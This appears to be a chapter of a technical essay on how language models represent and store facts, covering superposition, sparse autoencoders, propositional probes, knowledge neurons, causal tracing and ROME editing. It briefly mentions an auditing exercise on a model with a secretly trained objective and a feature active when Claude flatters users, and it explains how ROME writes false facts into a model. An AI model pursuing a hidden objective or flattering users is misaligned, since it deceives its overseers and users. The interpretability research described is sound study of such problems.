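A model can also know facts that have no simple linear form, so failing to find one doesn't mean the model doesn't know the fact. Evan Hernandez and colleagues looked for linear formulas that turn a model's vector for a subject into its vector for the answer. They found good formulas for countries and their capitals but not for companies and their CEOs, although the models had learned both kinds of fact well. Jack Merullo and colleagues later reported that such formulas tend to exist when the subject and the answer often occur together in the training texts.

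### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the summing claim as

activation vector = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where each x is the strength of a feature and each W is its direction. One might expect a vector with only two entries to have room for two features, but three can share it if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

- A: (1, 0)
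- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with each of the others it is −0.5. If only A is present, the activation vector is (1, 0), and the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A common non-linear function called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, each has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and every reading is zero.

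How well this arrangement works depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the error is the sum of the squared differences between the true strengths and the readings. The error is then 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when three are. The table compares the triangle with two alternatives.

| Arrangement | Average error | *p* = 10% | *p* = 50% |
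|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular directions, no third feature | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Two opposite directions, the third perpendicular to both | 2*p*² | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Three directions 120 degrees apart | 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³ | 0.017 | 0.56 |

The top row assumes that the network always guesses *p* for the missing feature. All three arrangements do equally well at *p* = 1/3. The triangle is best below that value, and leaving a feature out is better above it, so feature superposition helps in this example only when the features are rare. The benefit also depends on the ReLU. Without the ReLU, the readings of −0.5 would count as errors whenever a single feature was present, and the triangle would always do worse than leaving one out.

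Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone produces such arrangements. Their network compresses a list of feature strengths into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the list, with a larger penalty for errors on more important features. With five features and two dimensions, it gave perpendicular directions to the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it encoded four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it encoded all five in a pentagon. Other researchers had speculated about superposition, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier clear demonstration in a neural network. They warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real models. A later analysis, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), made all the features equally important and described a partial stage in which directions already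 overlap while some features still have none.

Real models have far more room for features. Two random directions among gpt-oss-120b's 2,880 dimensions typically have an overlap of only about 0.02, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing features as directions from being able to read them all with a weighted sum, and finds that exponentially many features fit even when both are required. But nearly perpendicular directions are so common that finding them proves little. Park and colleagues reported that independent concepts were close to perpendicular in LLaMA-2, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes what that result means. Lee and colleagues note that random vectors would give much the same result.

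Superposition would explain why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. If there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron. Researchers then need a way to find the directions without knowing in advance what the features are.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most popular method is to train a second, much simpler network, called a **sparse autoencoder**, on the first network's activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The procedure has five steps.

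1. **Recording.** The researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the activation vector x for each token. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream at the middle layer.
2. **Encoding.** Each unit *i* of the autoencoder takes a weighted sum of x, adds a constant and applies a ReLU: f(i) = ReLU(e(i) · x + b(i)). There are many more units than entries in x.
3. **Decoding.** Each unit also has a direction d(i). The autoencoder adds these up, together with a constant vector c, to approximate the original activations: x̂ = c + f(1)d(1) + f(2)d(2) + …
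4. **Training.** The training program adjusts all these numbers to make the average of |x − x̂|² + λ × (f(1)|d(1)| + f(2)|d(2)| + …) as small as possible. The squared part penalises a poor reconstruction. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which makes every active unit costly, and here λ is just a constant that sets its weight.
5. **Labelling.** A person or another language model looks at the texts on which a unit is most active and describes what they have in common.

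The largest of Templeton and colleagues' three autoencoders had about 34 million units. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. But about 65% of the units were never active on a sample of ten million tokens, so only roughly 12 million were active at least once.

One of these units became famous for responding to the Golden Gate Bridge, which was the subject of almost all the texts on which it was most active. Anthropic reported that it responded to mentions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the autoencoder only on text. To check such labels more systematically, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of a unit from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). When they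 increased the bridge unit's activity, Claude's answers began to centre on the bridge, and Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, *Golden Gate Claude*. The ratings are evidence about whether the unit carries information about the bridge, and the intervention is evidence about whether the model uses that information.

The label fits less well when the unit is only weakly active. Templeton and colleagues found that the unit also activates weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that these weak activations make up most of the unit's activity, so the label gives false reassurance. A commenter on the post suggested ignoring any activity below about half of a unit's maximum. That would make the labels more accurate but hide activity that may still influence the model.

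Someone labeling a feature can also mistake a property of the text or the model for a concept. Chalmers gives the example of a unit for sycophancy, which is active when Claude flatters the user. People can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept, and the same may be true of Claude.

### Units that depend on the autoencoder

Units often split into more specific ones when a larger autoencoder is used. In a small language model that Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied in 2023, a single unit for base64 text (data written out as letters and digits) split into three in a larger autoencoder. This suggests that the units don't correspond to a fixed list of features inside the model, because a larger autoencoder should then find the same features and some rarer ones.

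The sparsity penalty can lead an autoencoder to have a unit for a concept even if the model has no corresponding feature. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for bridges and San Francisco, and a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge activates both with strength 1. An autoencoder with a unit for each direction reconstructs the result at a penalty of 2λ. A single unit pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction at a penalty of 1.41λ. So if the texts mention the bridge often enough and the autoencoder has enough units, training favors creating one for it. Templeton and colleagues observed that how large an autoencoder must be to have a unit for a concept is related to how often the concept occurs. Chalmers reports that just over half of London's 32 boroughs had their own units in the largest autoencoder, but it would be odd to conclude that Claude lacked concepts of the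 others.

Splitting doesn't invalidate the method, because a coarse and a fine dictionary may both be accurate, like maps at different scales. It is more worrying when a specific unit activates in place of a general one on some inputs and nobody notices. David Chanin and colleagues found units that seemed to represent "starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short", because a unit for that word had absorbed the information. Anyone who relied on the general unit would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't represented the word's first letter.

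Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether plausible labels show that a model has learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. For each autoencoder, a language model wrote labels for 100 units, then used each label to judge whether the right words were marked in a text. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random copies largely overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

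The likely explanation is that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. If each occurrence of "serendipitous" enters the network as the same vector, a unit can learn to detect the word at any layer, and that unit is easy to label. Heap and colleagues found that units in the random copies responded mostly to one or a few tokens, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. They conclude that the usual scores are useful but not sufficient.

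This casts doubt on the scores more than on every unit with a good label. There is no reason to expect a random network to produce similar activations for the English and Japanese names of the Golden Gate Bridge, let alone for a photograph of it. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work on chess by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who used autoencoders and found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

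### Days of the week on a circle

Some features don't fit along a line. If a single direction encoded the days of the week in order, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends, even though they are adjacent. Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year each in a circle. Each day is about 51 degrees from the next, so going two days forward means turning by about 103 degrees. Engels and colleagues also intervened on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models computed answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They found evidence that the models use the circles for the calculation.

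This refutes the strong version of the hypothesis if a direction has to be a single line, and Lee and colleagues list it as a counterexample. But individual days can still be read from the activations with a weighted sum and a threshold. The dot product with Monday's position is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less for the other days, so a threshold between 0.62 and 1 picks out Monday. Chris Olah of Anthropic has replied that "linear" should mean that features combine by addition and grow by scaling, which allows a feature to take up two or more dimensions. Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders, by looking for groups of related units. A plain list of active units would include one for Monday and one for Tuesday but wouldn't show that Tuesday follows Monday.

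The survey also includes other shapes. Several models place numbers on a spiral when they add them. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that encode a token's position in the *size* of a vector, which directions alone can't capture. Recurrent networks are an older type that reads a sequence step by step. The strong version, in which every feature is a direction, is therefore false. A looser version, in which most features are single directions and some take up a few dimensions, still describes many results.

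### Sparse autoencoders compared with simpler tools

Researchers have changed the method in several ways since 2024. Many now drop the sparsity penalty and instead keep only a fixed number of the most active units for each token; Heap and colleagues kept 32. Another variant, the transcoder, predicts a component's output from its input, which makes it more suitable for studying computation. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoder features are also easier to interpret than those of sparse autoencoders.

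Sparse autoencoders have been disappointing in comparisons with simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues classified texts in 113 data sets. Probes that used autoencoder units sometimes beat ordinary probes on raw activations, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve results. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a simple linear probe detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and gave work on the autoencoders a lower priority. In *AxBench*, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that prompting a model to write about a particular concept worked better than steering it with autoencoder units.

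Kenny Peng and colleagues reply that these comparisons test the wrong use of sparse autoencoders. A researcher needs a chosen property and labelled examples of it to train a probe, whereas an autoencoder can find properties that nobody thought to look for. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, four teams tried to discover an objective that other researchers had secretly trained into a model. Three succeeded using tools that included sparse autoencoders, but they also had the training data, so it is hard to say how much the autoencoders helped. The reply seems right about exploration, but someone who wants to know whether a model knows a particular fact has already chosen the property, and the comparisons favour a probe for that.

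### Concepts are not yet propositions

Even a perfect list of active features would leave out much of what a model represents. Chalmers asks us to imagine that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. The model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", or processing a news report that a flood has killed humans. The list is the same in each case, and no entry on its own is a proposition.

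The binding problem is also a difficulty for the summing claim, since a plain sum of the directions for John, hitting and Mary is the same whether John hit Mary or Mary hit John. Language models distinguish the two cases, so their activations must contain more than that sum.

Some networks have directions that each represent a whole proposition. The direction for "E6 is mine" in the Othello network encodes a complete claim, and Chalmers thinks a unit for unsafe code in Claude may represent a proposition too. But a network can't have a separate direction for every proposition, because there are too many. A thousand subjects, a hundred relations and a thousand objects make 100 million simple propositions, about three times the number of units in the largest autoencoder.

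The network could also use Hinton's solution, which gives each concept a separate direction for each role. This works for one event at a time but fails for "John hit Mary and Ann hit Bob". The active directions show that John and Ann are the hitters and that Mary and Bob are the victims, but not who hit whom. The network also has to bind each hitter to a victim.

When a proposition is active in a system, the system may hold any of several attitudes towards it. It might believe that Australians are unsuccessful, have this as a goal, or suppose it for the sake of argument, and it would behave very differently in each case. Chalmers therefore distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which aims to find a system's concepts, from **propositional interpretability**, which aims to find its beliefs, goals and other attitudes. His long-term target is a "thought log", a running record of a system's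 attitudes. For a chess program, it might contain the goal of winning and a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win. A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. He suggests recording only the active attitudes or the most important ones.

### Propositional probes

Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) built a method that addresses part of this problem. Chalmers illustrates it with LivesIn(Greg, Italy), the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. One probe detects names in the activations, and another detects countries. A third matches each name with its country using a "binding subspace", a small set of dimensions in which vectors that belong together have similar values.

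Suppose that a prompt says that Greg lives in Italy and Laura in France, and that the binding subspace has only two dimensions. (The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.) Let the values be (1, 0) for Greg, (0, 1) for Laura, (0.9, 0.2) for Italy and (0.1, 0.8) for France. The dot products are then:

| | Italy | France |
|---|---|---|
| Greg | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Laura | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The method pairs each country with the name that has the higher value, and outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and LivesIn(Laura, France). With 60 names and 15 countries, a separate probe for every proposition would mean 900 probes. This method needs only one probe to distinguish the names, another to distinguish the countries, and a single binding subspace for all the combinations. Feng and colleagues trained their probes on simple sentences built from templates, and the probes still worked on versions of the texts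 rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish.

The method solves the pairing problem for John, Mary, Ann and Bob, at least in a small artificial world. It helps much less with *kill* and *humans*. The relation "lives in" seems to come from the design of that world, where a country can only be somebody's home, rather than from anything the probes read. Given a prompt in which Greg has never lived in Italy, the probes might well pair him with Italy anyway. They also don't show whether the model accepts a proposition or merely represents it as something stated in the text. Chalmers suggests combining binding probes with sparse autoencoders so that researchers wouldn't need to list the concepts in advance, but he thinks much work remains.

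These propositions also differ from the fact about the Eiffel Tower. The prompt states where Greg lives, but the tower's location has to come from the weights. If a direction for being in Paris becomes active as the model processes the tower's name, the feature account describes that result but not how the weights produce it. And active directions can't account for what a model knows when it isn't running, because it has no activations then.

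## Where facts are stored: neurons, layers or the whole network

If an idle model knows where the Eiffel Tower is, the knowledge must be in its weights. On the localist account, particular weights hold this fact, and a researcher could find and change them without disturbing the model's other knowledge. The eight-weight memory showed that facts can be separate even when every weight helps to store several of them. Whether trained language models work that way is an empirical question. Since about 2020, researchers have variously reported that a single fact is stored in a handful of neurons, in a band of layers, or in no particular place.

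### Neurons as keys and values

The localist account began with a way of writing the MLP layer. Each neuron has its own row k in the layer's first matrix and its own column v in the second. For a token's vector x and the layer's non-linear function f, we can therefore write the output as

MLP(x) = f(k₁ · x)v₁ + f(k₂ · x)v₂ + f(k₃ · x)v₃ + …

Each neuron compares the incoming vector with its key k and adds its value v to the residual stream in proportion to the match. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021) that trained layers work as memories of this kind. They collected the training texts that activated a sample of neurons most strongly, and human annotators found recognisable patterns in them. One neuron responded to texts about the military that ended in "base" or "bases". In the upper layers, the word that a neuron's value favoured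 most matched the real next word far more often than chance.

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) claimed that some neurons hold facts, unlike a neuron that responds to military texts ending in "base". They gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". For each MLP neuron, they raised the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and measured the slope of the probability of "Dublin" at each step. Multiplying each slope by the step size and adding the results approximates how much probability "Dublin" would lose if that neuron alone were set to zero. They kept only neurons that scored highly under most phrasings of the same fact, which should exclude neurons that merely react to the wording.

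This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Setting neurons chosen only for their high activation to zero lowered it by 1.5%. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, and two facts about different relations shared almost none.

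Dai and colleagues largely fixed the figure of four neurons per fact in advance, because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average was between two and five. Facts must also share some neurons. The experiments covered 27,738 facts, and four separate neurons for each would take more than 110,000, but BERT has only 36,864 MLP neurons. The 29% drop in the right answer's probability is relative, for example from 60% to 43%, so the right answer may well still rank first.

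Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. They looked for the neurons that make BERT choose "these" or "those" before a plural noun, and "this" or "that" before a singular one. The same neuron turned up for every plural pair they tried, and another turned up for most of the singular ones. Silencing the plural neuron also made words like "both" and "several" less probable, although the search had used only the four demonstratives. But it made "scattered" less probable too, and that word is more common with plural nouns but can also go with a singular one ("scattered rioting"). The neuron seems to track which words tend to occur together, more than a grammatical rule.

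Silencing the neurons for the plural reversed BERT's choice of word in at most 5.2% of cases. An effect this small is a problem for the localist view, even though the existence of such neurons fits it. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the test.

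### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked for facts at the scale of whole layers. Their experiment with the Space Needle, in which they add noise to the name and then restore one activation, yields three probabilities for "Seattle", and they define two quantities from these:

total effect = p(clean run) − p(noisy run)

indirect effect = p(noisy run with one activation restored) − p(noisy run)

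They computed both for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, restoring activations at each layer and at different positions in the sentence. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, or almost half. The effect at the name was a new finding, whereas restoring late layers at the end of the prompt was expected to help because the model produces its answer there.

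Two further results pointed to the MLP layers. Restoring MLP outputs at the end of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues also restored the vector at a low layer while keeping the later MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values, and the restoration stopped helping. When they restored a higher layer instead, keeping the later MLP outputs noisy made little difference. The model's answer therefore depends on how the MLP layers in between process the name. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers take in a subject and add learned information about it, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

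Dai's team found most of their knowledge neurons in BERT's top layers, while this team found its effect in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Dai's team measured activations at the gap where the model gives its answer, and the second team found its effect at the subject's name. A more serious difficulty is that when Niu and colleagues traced grammatical examples, the division into an early site at the name and a late site at the end of the prompt disappeared, even in averages over many examples. Many individual facts didn't show the division either.

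### Writing a fact into one matrix

If a middle MLP layer is a memory, it should be possible to write a new fact into it. Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to do this. ROME treats W, the second matrix of a single MLP layer, as an outer-product memory whose keys are patterns of activity over all the layer's neurons (6,400 in GPT-2 XL). The fact is therefore confined to a layer, but not to a single neuron. ROME takes three steps to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

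1. **Find the key.** Run the model on about 50 short random texts, each followed by "Space Needle", and average the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the name. Call the result k.
2. **Find the value.** Search for an output vector v that would make "Paris" the likely completion if the layer produced it at that token. The search also penalises any change in what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle doesn't turn into something else.
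3. **Write the pair into the matrix:**

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here v − Wk is the gap between the output we want and the layer's current output, and C records how the entries of typical keys vary together, as estimated from Wikipedia text. If we multiply the new matrix by k, the factors containing C cancel and the result is exactly v. For any other key k′, the output shifts by the same gap times (k′ᵀC⁻¹k) ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k). The factor C⁻¹ keeps these side effects as small as possible over typical keys, but it can't remove them all, because a model stores facts about far more subjects than the key has entries. The edit slightly changes nearly all of the matrix's ten million weights.

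To test the method, Meng and colleagues compiled a data set of false statements called CounterFact. After each edit, they checked whether the new answer was more probable than the true one, both on the edited prompt and on paraphrases. They also checked whether the old answer remained more probable for similar subjects, such as other things in Seattle. The table gives the percentage of successes on GPT-2 XL.

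| | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning teaches the model the new answer but also spreads it to subjects that should have kept their old answers, a problem ROME mostly avoids. The edits could also affect open-ended text. After an edit saying that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still wrongly placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

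Edits worked best at the last token of the name and in the middle layers, with paraphrase scores peaking at layer 18. Because tracing had found roughly the same place, Meng and colleagues concluded that they had a good idea of where and how the model stores facts.

### An edit can succeed in the wrong place

In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues checked this agreement one fact at a time, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best at the layer where that fact has its largest tracing effect. They found almost no such relationship. The choice of layer strongly affected an edit's success, but the same layers worked well for most facts, regardless of their tracing results. When they redefined the task so that an edit, like restoration, had to bring back the right answer despite a noisy name, tracing improved their predictions of success,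 but only slightly.

Changing part of a network can change its answer even if the fact was stored elsewhere. Suppose that weights in layer 10 link the Space Needle to Seattle, and that nothing in layer 20 concerns the Space Needle. Layers only add to the residual stream, so an editor can make layer 20 add the vector for Paris minus the vector for Seattle whenever it receives the vector for the Space Needle. The model will then answer "Paris", even when the question is paraphrased, but the weights in layer 10 will still link the Space Needle to Seattle. If the editor undoes the change in layer 20, the model will answer "Seattle" again.

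The same inference is no more reliable for activations. Restoring the vector for "Space Needle" gives the model back the information that identifies the building. Any later step that needs this information will then work again, whether or not that step supplies the city.

To examine what ROME writes into a model, Niu and colleagues used it to edit facts from three relations in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. On the edited prompts, the success rate was above 99% in five of the six combinations of model and relation, and 96.37% in the other. It was much lower on two new tests. In the synonym test, an edit should carry over to another way of expressing the same thing. A model edited to give Anaxagoras's field as linguistics instead of philosophy, for instance, should also call him a linguist. In the symmetry test, a model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada should also complete "Rome is the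 capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for "toothache" but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

Yao and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2023. If an edit changes the computer scientist Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model's answer about the city where he studied should change from Dublin to Boston. Edited models passed such tests about half the time, compared with about 90% for tests that simply paraphrased the edited fact.

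The symmetry failures are weaker evidence than the toothache example. Meng and colleagues had already said that their edits work in only one direction, and unedited models often fail to reverse facts too, so ROME's edits may resemble the way models normally store facts. In the toothache example, the model recommended a dentist before the edit, whichever name the prompt used for the condition. The edit changed the answer for one string of words and left the rest of what the model knew about toothache in place, as the edit to layer 20 would.

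Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers contain "token expression patterns" and no knowledge, which goes further than these tests can support. The tests show that what ROME inserts isn't knowledge on any account that requires a stable disposition to answer, but they don't show the same of what the model learned in training.

### One neuron for Barack Obama

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) resumed the search for single neurons, this time looking for ones that stand for a person or place rather than a fact. The title alludes to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

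They took 200 well-known people, places and other subjects and wrote prompts about each, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded how active every MLP neuron was at the end of the name, compared with its activity on 399 unrelated prompts, and ranked the neurons by

score = (average activity)² ÷ standard deviation

so that the top neuron is one that responds both strongly and steadily. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the top neuron was in the first six of the 28 layers for 99% of the names. For Barack Obama it was neuron 10,941 in layer 2, one of about half a million MLP neurons in the model.

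When Yona and colleagues multiplied that neuron's activation by −3, a score for the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 names, a comparable change harmed recall of the right subject without disrupting the model in general. They also tested whether setting a single neuron could restore recall when the name was missing. They took 109 questions for which the model had a correct answer among its top five tokens when it saw the real name. They replaced the name with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X the average vector of all the subjects. Setting the right subject's neuron to its usual value for that subject brought a correct answer back into the top five for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% when they set another subject's neuron or none. Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron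 as the correct spelling, and the names for Paris in various languages also shared a neuron.

It is remarkable that one neuron can do this, but the tests favour a positive result in two ways. Multiplying an activation by −3 replaces the neuron's contribution to the residual stream with three times its opposite, which could impair a model that would have worked well without the neuron. In the reverse test, the researchers chose the strength of the change separately for each subject, up to 200 times the normal difference, and they acknowledge that this may make the results look better than a fixed strength would.

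Some of the neurons may also respond to a word rather than to a person or place. The list gives the same neuron for Troy and Helen of Troy, which both end in the word "Troy". Yona and colleagues found early candidates in all seven models they tested, but the effects of changing them were much less consistent outside the Qwen2.5 family. In models from other developers, changing them often had no clear effect on recall.

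Even in the best case, the Obama neuron doesn't hold the fact that his wife is Michelle. It adds the same vector, at varying strength, whatever the question, and later layers have to produce "Michelle" for one question and "Hawaii" for another. If we compare the network to a lookup memory, the neuron helps to produce the key. Yona and colleagues describe such neurons as giving access to knowledge that the model may hold in a distributed form.

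### More than one route to the answer

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines which layers a name has to pass through before a model can answer. The researchers tested LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36, on 2,000 facts each, using prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

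Researchers ran the model normally up to a chosen layer, then fed that layer's vectors for "Angela Merkel" unchanged into every higher layer. The lowest layer at which the model still outputs "German" is the point after which the name needs no further processing. On average, this was layer 4.6 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 in Qwen, well below the middle of both networks.

They then tried leaving out some of those layers. They passed the vectors for "Angela Merkel" through only the layers they had selected, and at the layers in between they inserted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, which pull the model towards "English". At each step they jumped as far ahead as they could without losing "German", which gave them a short list of layers that is enough for the answer. The list averaged 5.9 stages in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as one. So no single layer retrieves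 the fact, at least for most of the facts they tested. About a third of LLaMA's lists and 79% of Qwen's left out at least one layer, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen much better than LLaMA.

When Hochman and colleagues also let the search use the later layers, it found a different list for more than 80% of the facts in both models. These alternative routes were longer and ended at about layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the facts, the researchers could join the start of one route to the end of the other.

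This kind of redundancy makes it hard to locate facts by deleting components, because another route may take over. But it isn't clear that the alternative routes do anything in an ordinary run. Hochman and colleagues say they may be leftovers from training that work only when someone forces the model to use them. The results are also better evidence about retrieval than about storage. A layer may be indispensable because its weights supply "German", or because it puts the vector into a form the next layer can use, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

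They could explain the mismatch that Hase's team found. If the name has to pass through several stages, an edit can succeed at any stage the model needs, even if the fact isn't stored there. The entity neurons are also consistent with this explanation, since a neuron in layer 2 could start a process that several more layers complete.

### Storage that depends on the question

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) argues that a model may store a fact partly in separate places for different kinds of question. Geva also proposed the key-value account and co-wrote the paper on entity neurons.

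The first experiment followed 230 facts through 105 saved stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. It tested each fact in six formats, including an open question, a gap to fill in, a multiple-choice question and a statement to judge true or false. If all formats drew on the same store, a model that could retrieve a fact in one format should also retrieve it in any other format it had already mastered. OLMo-3-7B failed to do so by the expected stage in 47.9% of 1,031 testable cases, and a model with 32 billion weights failed in 50.3%.

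A simpler explanation for some of these failures could be that the model holds the fact weakly in a single store shared across formats. Many people can pick out the capital of Kazakhstan from four options but can't name it unprompted, and we don't conclude that they have two memories of it. Similarly, facts that OLMo first got right in a multiple-choice or true-or-false format often failed to carry over to other formats, while facts it could already produce by itself carried over much more often.

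The second experiment is harder to explain in this way. For one fact in one format, such as an open question about the official language of France, a training program searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads that met three conditions:

- Switching them off ruins the answer.
- Copying their activations into a prompt without the country's name brings the answer back.
- Neither change affects other facts in that format, or the same fact in other formats.

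For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off such sets reduced accuracy in the chosen format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, and by no more than 8% elsewhere. Elhelo and colleagues measured this on phrasings they had not used in the search.

Here, one question format fails while the others still work. With plain redundancy, the model could use any of several copies of a fact for any question, so switching off one copy should leave every format working.

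The researchers then let Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, reason in writing before it answered. On a set of facts about landmarks and their countries, switching off the components for the format in use lowered accuracy by 12% to 30% with reasoning, and by 20% to 72% without it. Switching off the components for a different format lowered accuracy more with reasoning (11% to 31%) than without it (at most 8%). Apparently a model that reasons in writing can retrieve a fact using components for other kinds of question.

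However, the program searched specifically for separate sets of components. Its results show that such sets exist, but not that most of the components that store a fact are specific to one format. Some of the components might also link a type of question to a shared store, in which case the formats would differ in how the model retrieves the fact. The separation was less clean for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions than for formats in which the model produces the answer itself, and the experiments covered only facts that the models knew well. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the components used to recall a fact are partly specific to the format.

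### How many facts fit into a weight

Another way to test the localist account is to measure how much information models can store. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li did this with models trained on invented biographies. The models could reproduce about 2 bits of information per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about half as much when it appeared 100 times. With 1,000 repetitions, even models without MLP layers came close to 2 bits per weight. Attention weights can evidently store facts too, whatever MLP layers do in ordinary models.

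John Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them only by memorizing them. The models memorized about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised this only from about 3.5 to 3.8. It isn't surprising that these figures differ from the earlier ones, since the training data was different.

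There is a limit to how many facts any system can hold. If each of F subjects has one of V possible answers, there are V^F possible ways to fill in the table, and it takes F × log₂V bits to say which one is right. With W weights of *b* useful bits each, the number of facts can be at most

F = *b* × W ÷ log₂V

If the number of possible answers grows with the number of facts, this limit grows roughly as W ÷ log W. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *MLPs are Hebbians* that an MLP can reach that rate.

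The proof begins by treating the MLP as an associative memory. Let φ(x) be the pattern of neuron activations for an input x, and B the second matrix, so that MLP(x) = Bφ(x). Take any F inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, with outputs y₁, y₂ and so on, and let S be the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over those inputs. Now build an outer-product memory that stores each output y under its key φ(x), and multiply by S⁻¹ before looking anything up. This step, called whitening, evens out the overlaps among the keys. For a new input z, the memory returns

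average of yφ(x)ᵀ × S⁻¹φ(z) = B × S × S⁻¹φ(z) = Bφ(z) = MLP(z)

because every y is Bφ(x). So the MLP *is* a whitened associative memory, exactly and for every input, as long as S has an inverse. For that, there must be at least as many sufficiently varied examples as neurons.

The result holds for any such list of inputs, so it doesn't prove the localist account. If we filled the list with strings of gibberish, the MLP would be exactly equal to a memory for gibberish. We therefore can't use the equation to tell which facts a layer has stored. We had the same problem when we tried to split the small matrix into facts without knowing its keys.

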